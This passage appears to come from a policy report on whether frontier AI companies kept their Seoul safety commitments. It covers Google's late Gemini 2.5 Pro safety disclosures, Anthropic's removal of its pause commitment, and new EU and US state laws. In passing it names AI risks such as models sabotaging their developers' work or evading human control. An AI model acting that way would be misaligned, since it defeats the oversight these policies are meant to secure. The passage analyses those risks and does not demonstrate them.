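All nine companies had signed both texts, so signing cannot explain the differences between them. The first six had more staff for this work, more exposure to coming laws, and the Forum's guidance on writing frameworks. Wang and colleagues used no evidence from after 2024, so the frameworks that Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published in early 2025 did not raise their scores. The companies that later kept the Seoul promise well had already been doing more of this work. G42 is the main exception, because it published a framework with thresholds although it had taken no part in the White House commitments.

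### Early movers, late publishers and non-publishers

The summits made almost no difference to whether the three companies that moved early published a framework. Anthropic would have published one without either summit. OpenAI and Google DeepMind very probably would have too, perhaps a few months later than they did.

The Paris deadline most likely affected when Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI published their frameworks, rather than whether they did. All four would probably have needed one for European regulators within months. Zhang and colleagues also describe California's Senate Bill 53, which has required large frontier developers to publish frameworks since 1 January 2026. If that law would have passed without the summits, the summits brought publication forward by about eleven months at most. California's legislators had already called for written safety protocols in an earlier bill,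 SB 1047, three months before the Seoul summit, which weakens the objection that they copied a practice Seoul had spread.

Cohere, G42 and Naver are the companies least likely to have published without the summits. They had no framework before Seoul, and the laws expected at the time put less pressure on them than on the large American developers. Naver published well before the Paris deadline, possibly because its own government had co-hosted the Seoul summit. None of the three was among the leading developers, so the summits probably had the most influence on companies whose models posed the least severe risks. Nvidia is harder to judge. It signed days before the Paris summit and had published by March, so either the promise prompted the framework or Nvidia signed because its framework was nearly ready.

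The summits did not get a framework from Inflection, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute or Zhipu, and they probably got, at most, documents from IBM and Samsung that loosely fit the promise.

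## Whether companies kept their promises when keeping them became costly

A company loses far less by publishing a safety framework than by delaying a leading model. When the leading developers have faced or foreseen a choice between keeping a promise and meeting a release date, they have mostly loosened the promise. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, weeks before it published any safety results. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026, before the situation it feared had arisen.

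### The release of Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and said that it beat rival models on common tests "by meaningful margins". But it published no model card, the document in which a developer describes how it built and tested a model. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, were among the first to point out that this seemed to break promises Google had made to governments, including at Seoul. Google released the missing information in stages over the next five months:

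| Date in 2025 | Days after release | What Google disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 April | 8 | It had tested the model before release, and a report was "forthcoming" |
| 3 April | 9 | It had published no model card because the release was "experimental" |
| 16 April | 22 | A short model card that did not mention outside testers |
| 28 April | 34 | Another 17 pages on specific tests, mentioning outside testers but not naming them |
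| Late June | About 90 | A longer technical report |
| By 29 August | About 157 | The names of some outside testers, and the fact that AISI had received the model only after its release |

Google's main excuse for the delay was that the model was "experimental". Tulsee Doshi, who ran the Gemini product, explained that Google released such models in a limited way to collect feedback, and would publish a model card with the finished product. But TIME points out that a few days earlier Google had opened the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users, saying it wanted to get the model "into more people's hands asap".

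On 29 August the campaign group PauseAI UK published an open letter to Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, accusing the company of "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". Sixty British parliamentarians had signed it. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) now has 63 signatories: 14 from the House of Commons, 22 from the House of Lords and 27 from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

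The signatories asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to set a timetable for publishing safety reports, and to identify which governments and outside organisations had tested each model and when. Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from Seoul, and that its models went through rigorous checks, "including by U.K. AISI and other third-party testers" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*).

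That reply left out when AISI received the model. Google told TIME that it had shared the model with AISI only after releasing it on 25 March, so AISI's tests could not have affected the decision to launch.

### Whether Google broke the Seoul commitments

PauseAI's background paper, *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, argues that Google violated the spirit of paragraph I, on assessing risks before deployment, and "explicitly violated" paragraph VIII, on explaining the role of outsiders.

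The complaint under paragraph I is weak. Google had promised to assess the model before deploying it, and says it did. It had promised to consider outside results "as appropriate", which lets Google decide when to consider them. The text doesn't require a company to publish its assessment on the day of release. Nobody outside Google can confirm when it ran its tests, but late publication alone doesn't prove that it skipped them.

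The complaint under paragraph VIII is stronger. Google had promised to explain "how, if at all," governments and others take part in assessing the risks of its models. When Nolan and Kahn asked whether it had given Gemini 2.5 Pro to British or American government testers, it did not answer. Google could argue that the paragraph sets no deadline and that its framework already mentioned external evaluators in general terms. But the paragraph would be almost useless if a company could satisfy it without answering a direct question about its most capable model. Google seems to have failed to keep this promise for about five months, and then largely kept it under pressure.

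Google had broken a different promise more clearly. In July 2023 it told the White House that it would publish reports on all major public releases more powerful than the existing state of the art, and agreed that the reports should cover safety tests, including tests for dangerous capabilities. Nolan and Kahn judged that Gemini 2.5 Pro almost certainly qualified as such a release. The White House promise was therefore a stronger basis for criticizing Google than the Seoul text, although the British government had helped to write the Seoul text.

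Keeping the promise would not have burdened Google much. Google said it had finished its safety tests before the launch, so it only needed to write up the results sooner or release the model a few weeks later. It published the detailed results 34 days after the release, reporting "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas such as hacking. Delaying a release by that long matters when rivals release new models every few months, but far less than withholding a model altogether.

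Other signatories had similar lapses in 2025. OpenAI released Deep Research, a tool that carries out long online investigations, 22 days before publishing a safety report on it. The company published no report for GPT-4.1, arguing that it was "not a frontier model" because some other OpenAI models did better on many tests. The Seoul text allows that argument. Meta's model card for Llama 4 was about as short as Google's first one. xAI released Grok 4 the month before the letter to Google appeared, and had not published a safety report on it by then.

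### The British government's response

British ministers had several chances to criticise Google but did not. Feryal Clark, the junior minister, answered two parliamentary questions about Google's compliance with the Seoul commitments. The first, in June 2025, was whether the technology secretary would discuss compliance with Google. The second, in July, was how the government assessed Google's compliance for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Clark gave nearly the same answer to both, and Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025) records the second. Clark restated the government's general expectation of all signatories, gave no view on whether Google had complied, and welcomed Google's latest framework and its plans to publish safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe.

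The government may have been firmer in private. AISI depends on companies for access to their models, so ministers had a reason to avoid a public quarrel. Google had also given AISI earlier Gemini models to test. According to another parliamentary question, from January 2026, AISI received Gemini 3 before its release. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, would not give "a running commentary" on testing, according to Parallel Parliament. If AISI did get early access, Google had gone back to sharing models in advance. Criticism over the previous model may have helped, but so may the close relationship that officials had protected.

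Google kept its official recognition. On 11 December 2025, less than four months after the letter, the British technology department, DSIT, signed a partnership with Google DeepMind. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025) states that both parties "share a commitment to secure, responsible AI development". The partnership is voluntary and includes no money, according to DSIT's (2025) press release, so Google mainly gained standing and a closer working relationship with the government. Google also stayed on the official list of Seoul signatories.

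Neither Nolan nor TIME mentions a complaint from any other government. The pressure on Google came from journalists, campaigners and individual parliamentarians, who could embarrass the company but had no official recognition to withdraw from it.

### Anthropic's old rule on pausing

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was the first safety framework, and other companies copied it. Its first two versions defined levels of capability and the safeguards each required. If a model was about to reach the next level and the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would pause. It publicly promised not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe until its safeguards kept the risks "below acceptable levels".

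The rule had an exception in a footnote. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund on the blog of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), traces how the exception changed. Under the original policy of September 2023, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version allowed this if another developer had passed, or would soon pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then also put substantial effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

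The second version took effect in October 2024, five months after Anthropic signed the Seoul commitments and four months before the Paris summit. Under it, an ordinary competitor could trigger what had been an emergency exception. Many readers still thought the pause commitment was binding, and Williams and Freund criticise Anthropic for failing to correct them.

The old policy did make Anthropic do expensive work before the company dropped a much costlier promise. Anthropic developed and put in place what it calls ASL-3 protections, which include filters on the model's answers, access controls and stronger security for its weights. Williams and Freund report that Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3.0, stressed how much effort this took.

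### What replaced the old rule in February 2026

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. In it, Anthropic separates what it plans to do whatever its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) sets out both for four kinds of capability:

| What a model could do | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for all frontier developers |
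|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons | Keep its existing protections or improve them | Argue strongly that users and small teams won't become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Help expert-backed teams make new weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19 | Extend its existing protections to more uses, and inform policymakers about the worst threats | Make the same case for well-resourced attackers, probably with security that can resist states |
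| Sabotage its developer's work in ways that make a later catastrophe more likely | Report on its models' behaviour, its monitoring and the level of risk | Argue strongly that its models won't do this |
| Automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams | Pursue ambitious security research, log all critical development work, and publish reports with outside review | Argue strongly that neither states, nor malicious employees, nor the models themselves will cause a catastrophe |

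Anthropic used to require itself to secure its more advanced models against theft by states. It now lists this security among recommendations that it says it "cannot commit to following" unilaterally.

In return, Anthropic promised more disclosure. Every three to six months, it will publish a Risk Report that covers all its public models and some it uses only internally, and explains why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. It will also maintain a roadmap of safety goals and grade its own progress, though it describes these goals as "not hard commitments".

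Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, which it defined in version 3.0 as those that could compress two years of recent AI progress into one. If Anthropic has a clear lead, it will delay until it can make a strong case for safety. It will also delay if every competitor with such a model can make that case and Anthropic can't yet match their safeguards.

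Anthropic makes no promise to delay in a close race where at least one serious competitor has weak safeguards. This is probably both the most likely case and the one in which a pause would hurt the company most.

### The company's reasons and GovAI's assessment

Anthropic mainly argues that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one paused while the others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

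The argument depends on the difference between absolute and marginal risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten developers each add half a percentage point to the yearly chance of a catastrophe, for a total of about five points. If one developer pauses, it removes only half a point and gives up its influence over the other nine. But all ten can reason this way, and then none pauses, even if each considers the total risk intolerable.

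Williams and Freund describe a second reason. Crossing a threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause, so the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed one. A company that no longer has to stop may be more willing to admit that its model is dangerous.

There are signs that this pressure was real. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the next threshold for automating AI research, the ability to do the work of an entry-level researcher. It added that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later, in version 3.0 of its policy, it removed that threshold and kept only the higher one. This looks like raising a threshold that the next model was about to cross.

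In Anthropic's defence, removing the lower threshold probably spared it little immediate work. Crossing that threshold would have required Anthropic to explain how it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing their own goals, and it had already published a report on sabotage risks for Opus 4.6.

Williams and Freund were "rather negative" about version 3.0 at first but became more positive as they studied it. They worry that Anthropic is now more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and that companies that modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's will weaken them without offering more transparency in return. They also argue that actually pausing would have been a more convincing warning than reporting that the risk is too high but justifying the model's release anyway. They think that if the real problem is that companies can't act alone, Anthropic should push harder for regulation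 than it has.

But they doubt that Anthropic would ever have paused, and they think honesty about this is better than a promise the company wouldn't keep. They also note that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguards and that no other developer gives such a structured explanation of its decisions to proceed.

Williams and Freund are right that an honest policy is better than a misleading one, but that only supports announcing the change, not making it. Anthropic could also have kept a narrower promise, such as to stop above a stated level of absolute risk regardless of what its competitors did. Williams and Freund suggest less demanding commitments, such as a minimum level of spending on the roadmap or board approval before the company deploys its most capable models.

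### Paragraph IV and the right to revise

In paragraph IV of the Seoul commitments, the companies promised not to develop or deploy a model "at all" if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. They made no exception for cases where competitors acted recklessly. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is hard to reconcile with that promise, because it describes how the company would go ahead even if it judged the industry-wide risk from systems like its own to be high. The policy does set a serious procedure for continuing, requiring Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, to approve the Risk Report if the case for proceeding relied heavily on marginal risk.

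Anthropic could reply that the commitments let companies define their thresholds by any relevant factor, including what competitors do, so a threshold for marginal risk would comply. But such a threshold would give a company less reason to stop as the rest of the industry became more dangerous, which can hardly be what the governments at Seoul wanted.

Anthropic's better defence is the clause that lets companies change their approaches if they say so publicly and give reasons. Anthropic followed that procedure well. It announced the new version of its policy on the day it took effect and discussed its reasoning (Anthropic, 2026), and the policy itself explains the collective problem at length.

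Anthropic was less open about widening the exception in October 2024. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes a list of past changes, and the entry for that month covers eleven topics, from the timing of tests to the duties of staff, but does not mention competitors. The list includes only what Anthropic considered the most notable changes, and the company may have explained this one elsewhere. But the widened exception weakened the pause commitment more than most of the listed changes did.

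Whether version 3.0 broke the Seoul commitments therefore depends on whether the revision clause covers the promise to stop or only the methods of keeping it. The narrower reading fits the text better, because the companies wrote of evolving "approaches" and the promise to stop is more than an approach. On that reading, Anthropic withdrew from part of paragraph IV. But it withdrew in advance rather than secretly breaking the promise, and it has not been shown to have released a model that its old policy would have forbidden.

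### The versions since February 2026

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026 without restoring the pause commitment. In version 3.1, published in April, it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. In version 3.4 it went slightly further, writing that it "would strongly consider pausing" even in cases the policy doesn't cover. But a company was always free to pause, so neither statement gives outsiders a commitment they can hold Anthropic to.

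Some other changes strengthened oversight. Since version 3.2, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request outside reviews of Risk Reports, and it must approve the reviewers. In version 3.4, Anthropic promised to disclose when it removes material from the public version of a report. It also cut guaranteed access to the full text from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees, because some of the information had become too sensitive to share so widely.

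Anthropic has also rewritten the threshold for automated research twice since February. Under version 3.4, a model reaches the threshold if Anthropic's models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that probably include automation. Doubling means two years' progress in one, so in Anthropic's example, an industry whose effective computing power normally grows ninefold a year would have to achieve 81-fold growth (9 × 9) in a year.

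That second test measures how fast AI is progressing, not how much of the progress is due to AI. If other sources of progress slowed and automation made up the difference, the overall pace would stay the same and Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed. Anthropic's stated reason is that it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and it admits that this has "proven difficult to operationalize". But the example shows how much a company can change the meaning of a threshold by explaining it more precisely.

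### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

The Future of Life Institute's safety index of July 2026 provides the broadest evidence on other companies. Seven outside experts graded nine companies, using evidence on 37 indicators, and the institute averaged their grades. The index reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all "weakened or voided" their pledges to pause unilaterally, some by adding conditions about competitors. The reviewers objected to a "moving goalpost".

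The four companies had not promised the same thing in the first place, so they did not all retreat equally far:

- OpenAI had made one of the firmer promises, which it loosened with its later clause about competitors. The reviewers also want OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override its Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that advises on these decisions.
- Google DeepMind had promised least, and its framework already depended partly on other developers by the time of the Paris summit. The institute credits it with later adding manipulation, misaligned models and internal use to its framework, but tells it to reverse its "backsliding" on pausing.
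- Meta's record is mixed. It has dropped its "uniquely" test and added provisions on loss of control. Its overall position in the index rose from sixth to fourth, although the institute includes it among the companies that weakened their pause pledges.

The Future of Life Institute campaigns for restraint in AI development, and in 2023 it organised an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. The grades in its index depend partly on whether a company endorsed a public statement on superintelligence in October 2025 and whether it answered the institute's own survey. The reviewers also chose how to weight the evidence, and their individual grades are confidential. The grades are therefore partly a judgement about what companies ought to do. The finding about pause pledges is more reliable because anyone can compare the old and new frameworks, and Anthropic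 confirms the finding in its own case.

Dropping the pause commitment did little damage to Anthropic's standing, even with these reviewers. They told the company to reverse the change but still gave it a C+ overall, the same grade as in the previous edition and again the highest. Williams and Freund mention people who lost trust in the company's promises, but no government that objected. In June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend its model Fable 5, the toughest official action against the company that year, but it cited national security rather than a broken promise.

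Companies have still shown some restraint. The institute describes Anthropic's Mythos, which found thousands of unknown software flaws, as one of the systems companies considered too dangerous to release without strong restrictions. Anthropic waited until June 2026 to release a successor with safeguards, Fable 5, to the general public. However, it had removed references to hacking from its scaling policy in February, so that policy probably wasn't the reason it held Mythos back. A company may restrain itself because it fears the damage, the liability or its government's reaction, regardless of what its framework requires.

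According to the institute, Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the option of a joint pause within days of each other, and Hassabis said he would support one too. But they would stop only if developers in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time on terms that everyone could verify, whereas at Seoul each company had promised to stop by itself.

### What independent reviews would add

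A company's own account can reveal failures. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that it had completed one round of tests three days late, had left basic techniques out of some tests, and had not designed one set of tests to provide the safety margin its policy required. It judged that none of this had created more than minimal risk. It then allowed itself six months between rounds of tests instead of three, and removed the fixed safety margin. These changes may have been sensible, but the same company had set the rules, found the breaches, judged how serious they were and rewritten the rules.

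An outside reviewer with access to internal records could separate some of those roles. In Google's case, a reviewer could have confirmed within days whether the company had finished its tests before 25 March and when AISI received the model. Instead, outsiders waited five months before Google told a journalist part of the answer. A published review would also have given ministers something to cite when asked whether Google had complied.

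Anthropic has promised two kinds of outside review. In the first, about once a year, a third party checks whether it followed its main procedures, such as publishing reports on time, but not whether the results were good. In the second, reviewers would receive almost the full text of its Risk Reports and publish their opinion of the evidence, the reasoning and anything Anthropic had left out of the public version. These reviewers must have relevant expertise, no financial interest in Anthropic and no close personal ties to its staff.

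However, Anthropic has to commission that fuller review only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out so much that outsiders can't judge its conclusions. The reviewers have 30 days to comment. Anthropic hopes eventually to wait for their comments before its board considers the report, but it doesn't promise to, so an unfavourable review could appear after the company had decided to go ahead. Anthropic says no well-established organisations do this work yet. Williams and Freund reply that a promise to hire such organisations would encourage people to set them up.

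Reviews would help most with the cheaper promises. In the invented example, better detection was enough to make the company keep a promise that cost £6 million. But withholding a valuable model would cost it £200 million, while breaking its promise to do so would cost only £20 million even if exposure were certain. Reviews wouldn't make the company withhold the model unless someone attached a much larger penalty to what they found.

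A reviewer who checks only the current version of a policy would also miss the most important change at Anthropic. Under version 3.4, a company that continues in a close race despite high risk may be fully compliant. To find out whether a signatory has kept its word since Seoul, a reviewer would have to compare its conduct with both the commitments it signed in May 2024 and its current framework.

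## What moved companies after Paris: later summits or new laws

After February 2025, new laws did more than the later summits to get AI developers to act. Summit hosts turned to other subjects, while the European Union, California and New York required the largest developers by law to have safety frameworks. Meta and xAI then published fuller frameworks. But the laws cover only a few companies, and none of the four original signatories that had not published a framework by the Paris summit appears to have published one since.

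The period after Paris is a useful test because official attention faded while legal pressure grew. If official attention was keeping companies at work on their frameworks, that work should have slowed. If companies were responding to law, the work should have continued at the companies the new laws covered. The test is imperfect because models also became far more capable, which gave the leading developers their own reasons to revise their frameworks.

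### No official review at Paris

The companies had promised to publish by the Paris summit, so that was the obvious time to ask which of them had. No government published an answer. The participating governments' closing statement noted the voluntary commitments from the earlier summits, as leaders had done at Seoul, but did not say which companies had kept them. Two private organisations, METR and the Midas Project, counted the companies that had published. If ministers raised the matter privately with Mistral or Inflection, no public result followed.

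The governments had also missed their own target of developing proposals on thresholds before the summit. The Paris statement contained no thresholds. Governments still had no common ones in November 2026, when *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that their latest declaration set no shared risk limits. This left them poorly placed to criticise companies for vague thresholds.

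Nearly 60 countries endorsed the Paris statement, but two of the most important, Britain and the United States, did not. Their reasons were almost opposite, according to Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a collection of essays from the research centre Carnegie India. Britain objected that the statement was unclear about global governance and did not go far enough on national security. The American vice-president, JD Vance, wanted discussion to shift towards AI's opportunities and warned that excessive European regulation could impede innovation. Nine of the sixteen companies that originally signed the Seoul commitments were American, so more than half could now expect little interest from their own government in whether they had kept a promise about severe risks.

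Singh and colleagues also counted references to "AI safety" in the four summit declarations and found 15 at Bletchley, 14 at Seoul, 6 at Paris and none at Delhi in February 2026. A word count is a crude measure, partly because governments had begun to write "security" instead of "safety". Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute days after the Paris summit, but the institute continued to test models for dangerous capabilities. Much more than the wording changed, though, and by 2026 the summits were mainly about sovereignty, investment and adoption, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

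### What companies promised at Delhi

India hosted the next summit and wanted to discuss how AI could help people who had so far gained little from it. Thirteen companies signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. They promised to publish anonymised, aggregated information about how people use their systems, to help governments understand the effects on jobs and productivity. They also promised to test their systems in more languages and cultural settings.

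Fortune (2026) called the Delhi commitments "a pair of safety commitments", but neither is about weapons, hacking or loss of control. The companies also did not promise to report on their Seoul frameworks. This was a missed opportunity, because many of them had made the Seoul commitments too. The Asia Group, a consultancy, names eleven of the companies, including seven Seoul signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

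The promise to publish usage data is at least easy to check. But it required little new work from the leading companies, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already published studies of how people use their products. Sceptics had likewise complained that the Seoul commitments required little of the three companies that already had frameworks.

The Delhi summit won much wider support from governments than earlier summits had. Singh and colleagues count 92 countries behind its declaration, including China, Russia, Britain and the United States. They also note that one of its working groups proposed the AI Safety Commons, a shared repository of methods for testing AI systems. Safety was therefore still on the agenda, but companies no longer had to answer for it at the summits.

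### The Paris Call of November 2026

Severe risks returned to the agenda on 9 November 2026, when President Emmanuel Macron chaired a meeting of about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, most of whom joined by video. The meeting produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six countries and ten companies on the first day and stated that it remained open to others. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), a copy published a day later, also listed Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but no longer included the company Sakana AI.

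The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the Seoul commitments among the efforts that had "laid the groundwork" for cooperation. But only five of the original Seoul signatories signed it: Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Stanciuc notes that Google, Meta, China and the United States did not join, although the American treasury secretary took part in the discussion.

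The developers that signed promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also promised to support testing by qualified outsiders, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in ways consistent with existing arrangements. They committed to having mechanisms for shutting down models under their control, including during training and internal use. This promise is more concrete than most of the Seoul text, but the signatories did not say how dangerous a model would have to be before they shut it down.

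| | Seoul, May 2024 | Delhi, February 2026 | Paris Call, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies at launch | 16 | 13 | 10 |
| Original Seoul signatories among them | 16 | At least 7 | 5 |
| Main promises | A published framework with thresholds, mitigations and a rule for stopping | Data on how people use AI, and tests in more languages | Disclosure of known risks, some outside testing, and means of shutting models down |
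| Deadline | The next summit | None reported | None |
| Way of checking delivery | None | None reported | None |

Neither later agreement sets a fixed date for a public document, the one feature of Seoul that seems to have worked. The Paris Call's signatories did promise to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognise, under those authorities' oversight. Taken seriously, that is a voluntary promise to accept regulation, and it could matter more in the long run, but its value depends on which standards each country adopts.

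### Promises made to a home government

Google and Meta were willing to make voluntary promises in 2026, but they preferred to make them in Washington. Six weeks before the Paris Call, after a meeting with President Trump, they signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with Anthropic, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a four-point plan centred on internal controls and independent audits. The accord left room for later federal legislation, according to the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026).

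The administration soon set the kind of deadline that the Paris Call lacked. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the SI Force, a White House body, gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. They also describe the administration's existing approach as, in effect, a licensing regime in which developers need approval to release their most advanced models. Companies had good reason to take seriously a "morally binding" promise to a government that had already forced Anthropic to suspend a model that June.

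This weakens the view that recognition alone moves companies. Macron could offer a ceremony, other heads of government and wide press coverage, yet three of the largest American developers signed only the text that their own government wanted. They may have valued Trump's approval more than Macron's, but the American government could also block their releases, so they had much more than approval to lose.

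Companies still sign promises to people who have no power over them. LaCasse reported on 4 December, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI were among those backing ten "Dumfries House Principles". The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity, drafted them after King Charles invited those involved to a meeting in Scotland. A king's invitation is about as pure a form of recognition as a country can offer. This one led to principles for "human-centred" AI within two months, so companies evidently still value recognition.

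### How voluntary frameworks became a legal duty

While the summits were discussing other things, three legislatures made much of the Seoul promise compulsory:

| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | General-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ calculations in training | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations |
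| Companies that need a framework | Providers of those models in the EU | Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million | Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million |
| Who sees the framework | The EU's AI Office, with a public summary where needed | Everyone | Everyone |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
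| In effect | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

The EU's AI Act requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out a way to do so. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act. Signatories write a safety and security framework, define tiers of risk, decide in advance what would make a risk acceptable, and agree to go ahead with a model only if its risks are acceptable. This is the closest legal equivalent to the pause commitment, and it has the same weakness, because each company defines "acceptable" for itself. The difference is that the AI Office can read the definition and challenge it.

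California's law, SB 53, followed in September 2025. Center Forward (2026) lists its main elements as published risk assessments and safety disclosures, reports of serious incidents, and protection for employees who raise concerns. Large developers also break the law if they ignore the framework they publish, whereas a company that did so under the Seoul commitments risked only embarrassment.

However, legislators left the conclusions of the frameworks to the companies. As Brookings observes, California chose transparency and disclosure over restrictions on model capabilities. If a framework has no rule for stopping, SB 53 doesn't supply one. A company can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and explains the change within 30 days. The Seoul text has a similar revision clause.

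Legal force may even discourage firm promises, since a company that writes "will pause" into the framework required by California's SB 53 can be fined if it doesn't pause. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, the month before SB 53 took effect, and kept it separate from its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. The separation let Anthropic change the voluntary policy without changing the document written for regulators, and it dropped its pause commitment two months later. The timing doesn't establish that Anthropic separated the documents for this purpose.

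New York's RAISE Act is nearly the same as California's law but has a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California (Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026)). The state does not have to release the reports under its public records law. New York opened a portal on 10 November where large developers must register by 1 January 2027 (Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026)). A week later the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026)). New York therefore has one office to register developers and another to act on breaches, neither of which existed under the Seoul commitments.

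Both American laws also define which risks are severe, which the companies at Seoul had left to themselves to decide. The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* reports that California's definition is serious injury to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage. New York uses the same figures and lists ways such harm could come about, including help with weapons, unsupervised cyberattacks and models that evade human control. These definitions tell a company which harms to consider but not how likely a harm must be before the company has to act, so they aren't thresholds of the sort ministers had in mind at Seoul.

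MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes Illinois's SB 315 as almost identical to the other two laws, except that it requires large developers to hire independent auditors. The law takes effect in 2027. The audit requirement may be the most important addition in any of the state laws, since Responsible Care improved under outside monitoring.

### Whether the fines are large enough

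The American fines are small for companies of this size. In the invented example used earlier, a company would spend £6 million to keep its promise. If it broke the promise, it would have a 20% chance of being exposed and losing £20 million. Adding a £1 million fine raises the expected loss from 0.2 × 20 = £4 million to 0.2 × 21 = £4.2 million, which is still less than £6 million, so the company still breaks its promise.

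The laws have more effect by making some breaches almost certain to be discovered. A state with a register of large developers will notice if one of them has published nothing. The chance of exposure is then close to 100% and the expected loss is £21 million, so the company publishes. But it is harder for the state to tell whether a company ran its tests properly, so the chance of exposure for poor testing stays low and the fine adds little.

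The EU, by contrast, could fine a company with worldwide sales of £100 billion as much as £3 billion. Even with a 20% chance of exposure, the expected loss would be £600 million, three times the £200 million that the hypothetical company would lose by withholding a valuable model. Of the penalties in force or forthcoming, only the EU's looks large enough to make a company keep an expensive promise, provided that the AI Office is willing to impose fines near the maximum.

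### Britain still without a law

Britain did the most to obtain the Seoul commitments but has not turned them into law, despite Labour's 2024 promise of binding rules. When Andy Burnham, by then prime minister, joined Macron's meeting in November, the account from the Prime Minister's Office, *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026), mentioned the risks of AI, the expertise of the AI Security Institute and work on international standards during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, but not legislation.

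British ministers still rely on voluntary commitments, as they did at Seoul. They have a respected testing institute and another international meeting to host, but a developer that ignores the ministers faces no British penalty.

### Meta, xAI and Mistral

xAI replaced its draft with a final framework in August 2025, the month that the EU's duties on general-purpose models began. xAI had agreed to follow the safety chapter of the EU's code, so it needed a proper framework by then in any case. No summit was near.

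Meta published its fuller framework between December 2025 and June 2026, within about six months of SB 53 taking effect and before the EU could impose fines. Meta had publicly refused to sign the EU's code, but the AI Act still applied to it.

The content of Meta's new framework is better evidence of the laws' influence than its date. Meta's first framework left out loss of human control, although ministers at Seoul had singled out that risk. The EU's code and the state laws then covered it, and Meta's new version includes it. Models had also become much more autonomous in the meantime, and Meta may have added the risk for that reason. Still, Meta could not ignore the legislators in the way it had been free to ignore the ministers.

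Mistral signed both the Seoul commitments and the EU's code, but had not published a full framework by June 2026. It may still have complied with the code, which requires companies to publish only a summary, and only where that would help to assess or reduce the risk. It was also probably too small for the Californian law, which applies only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. In November 2026 it signed the Paris Call, whose signatories are not asked for a framework.

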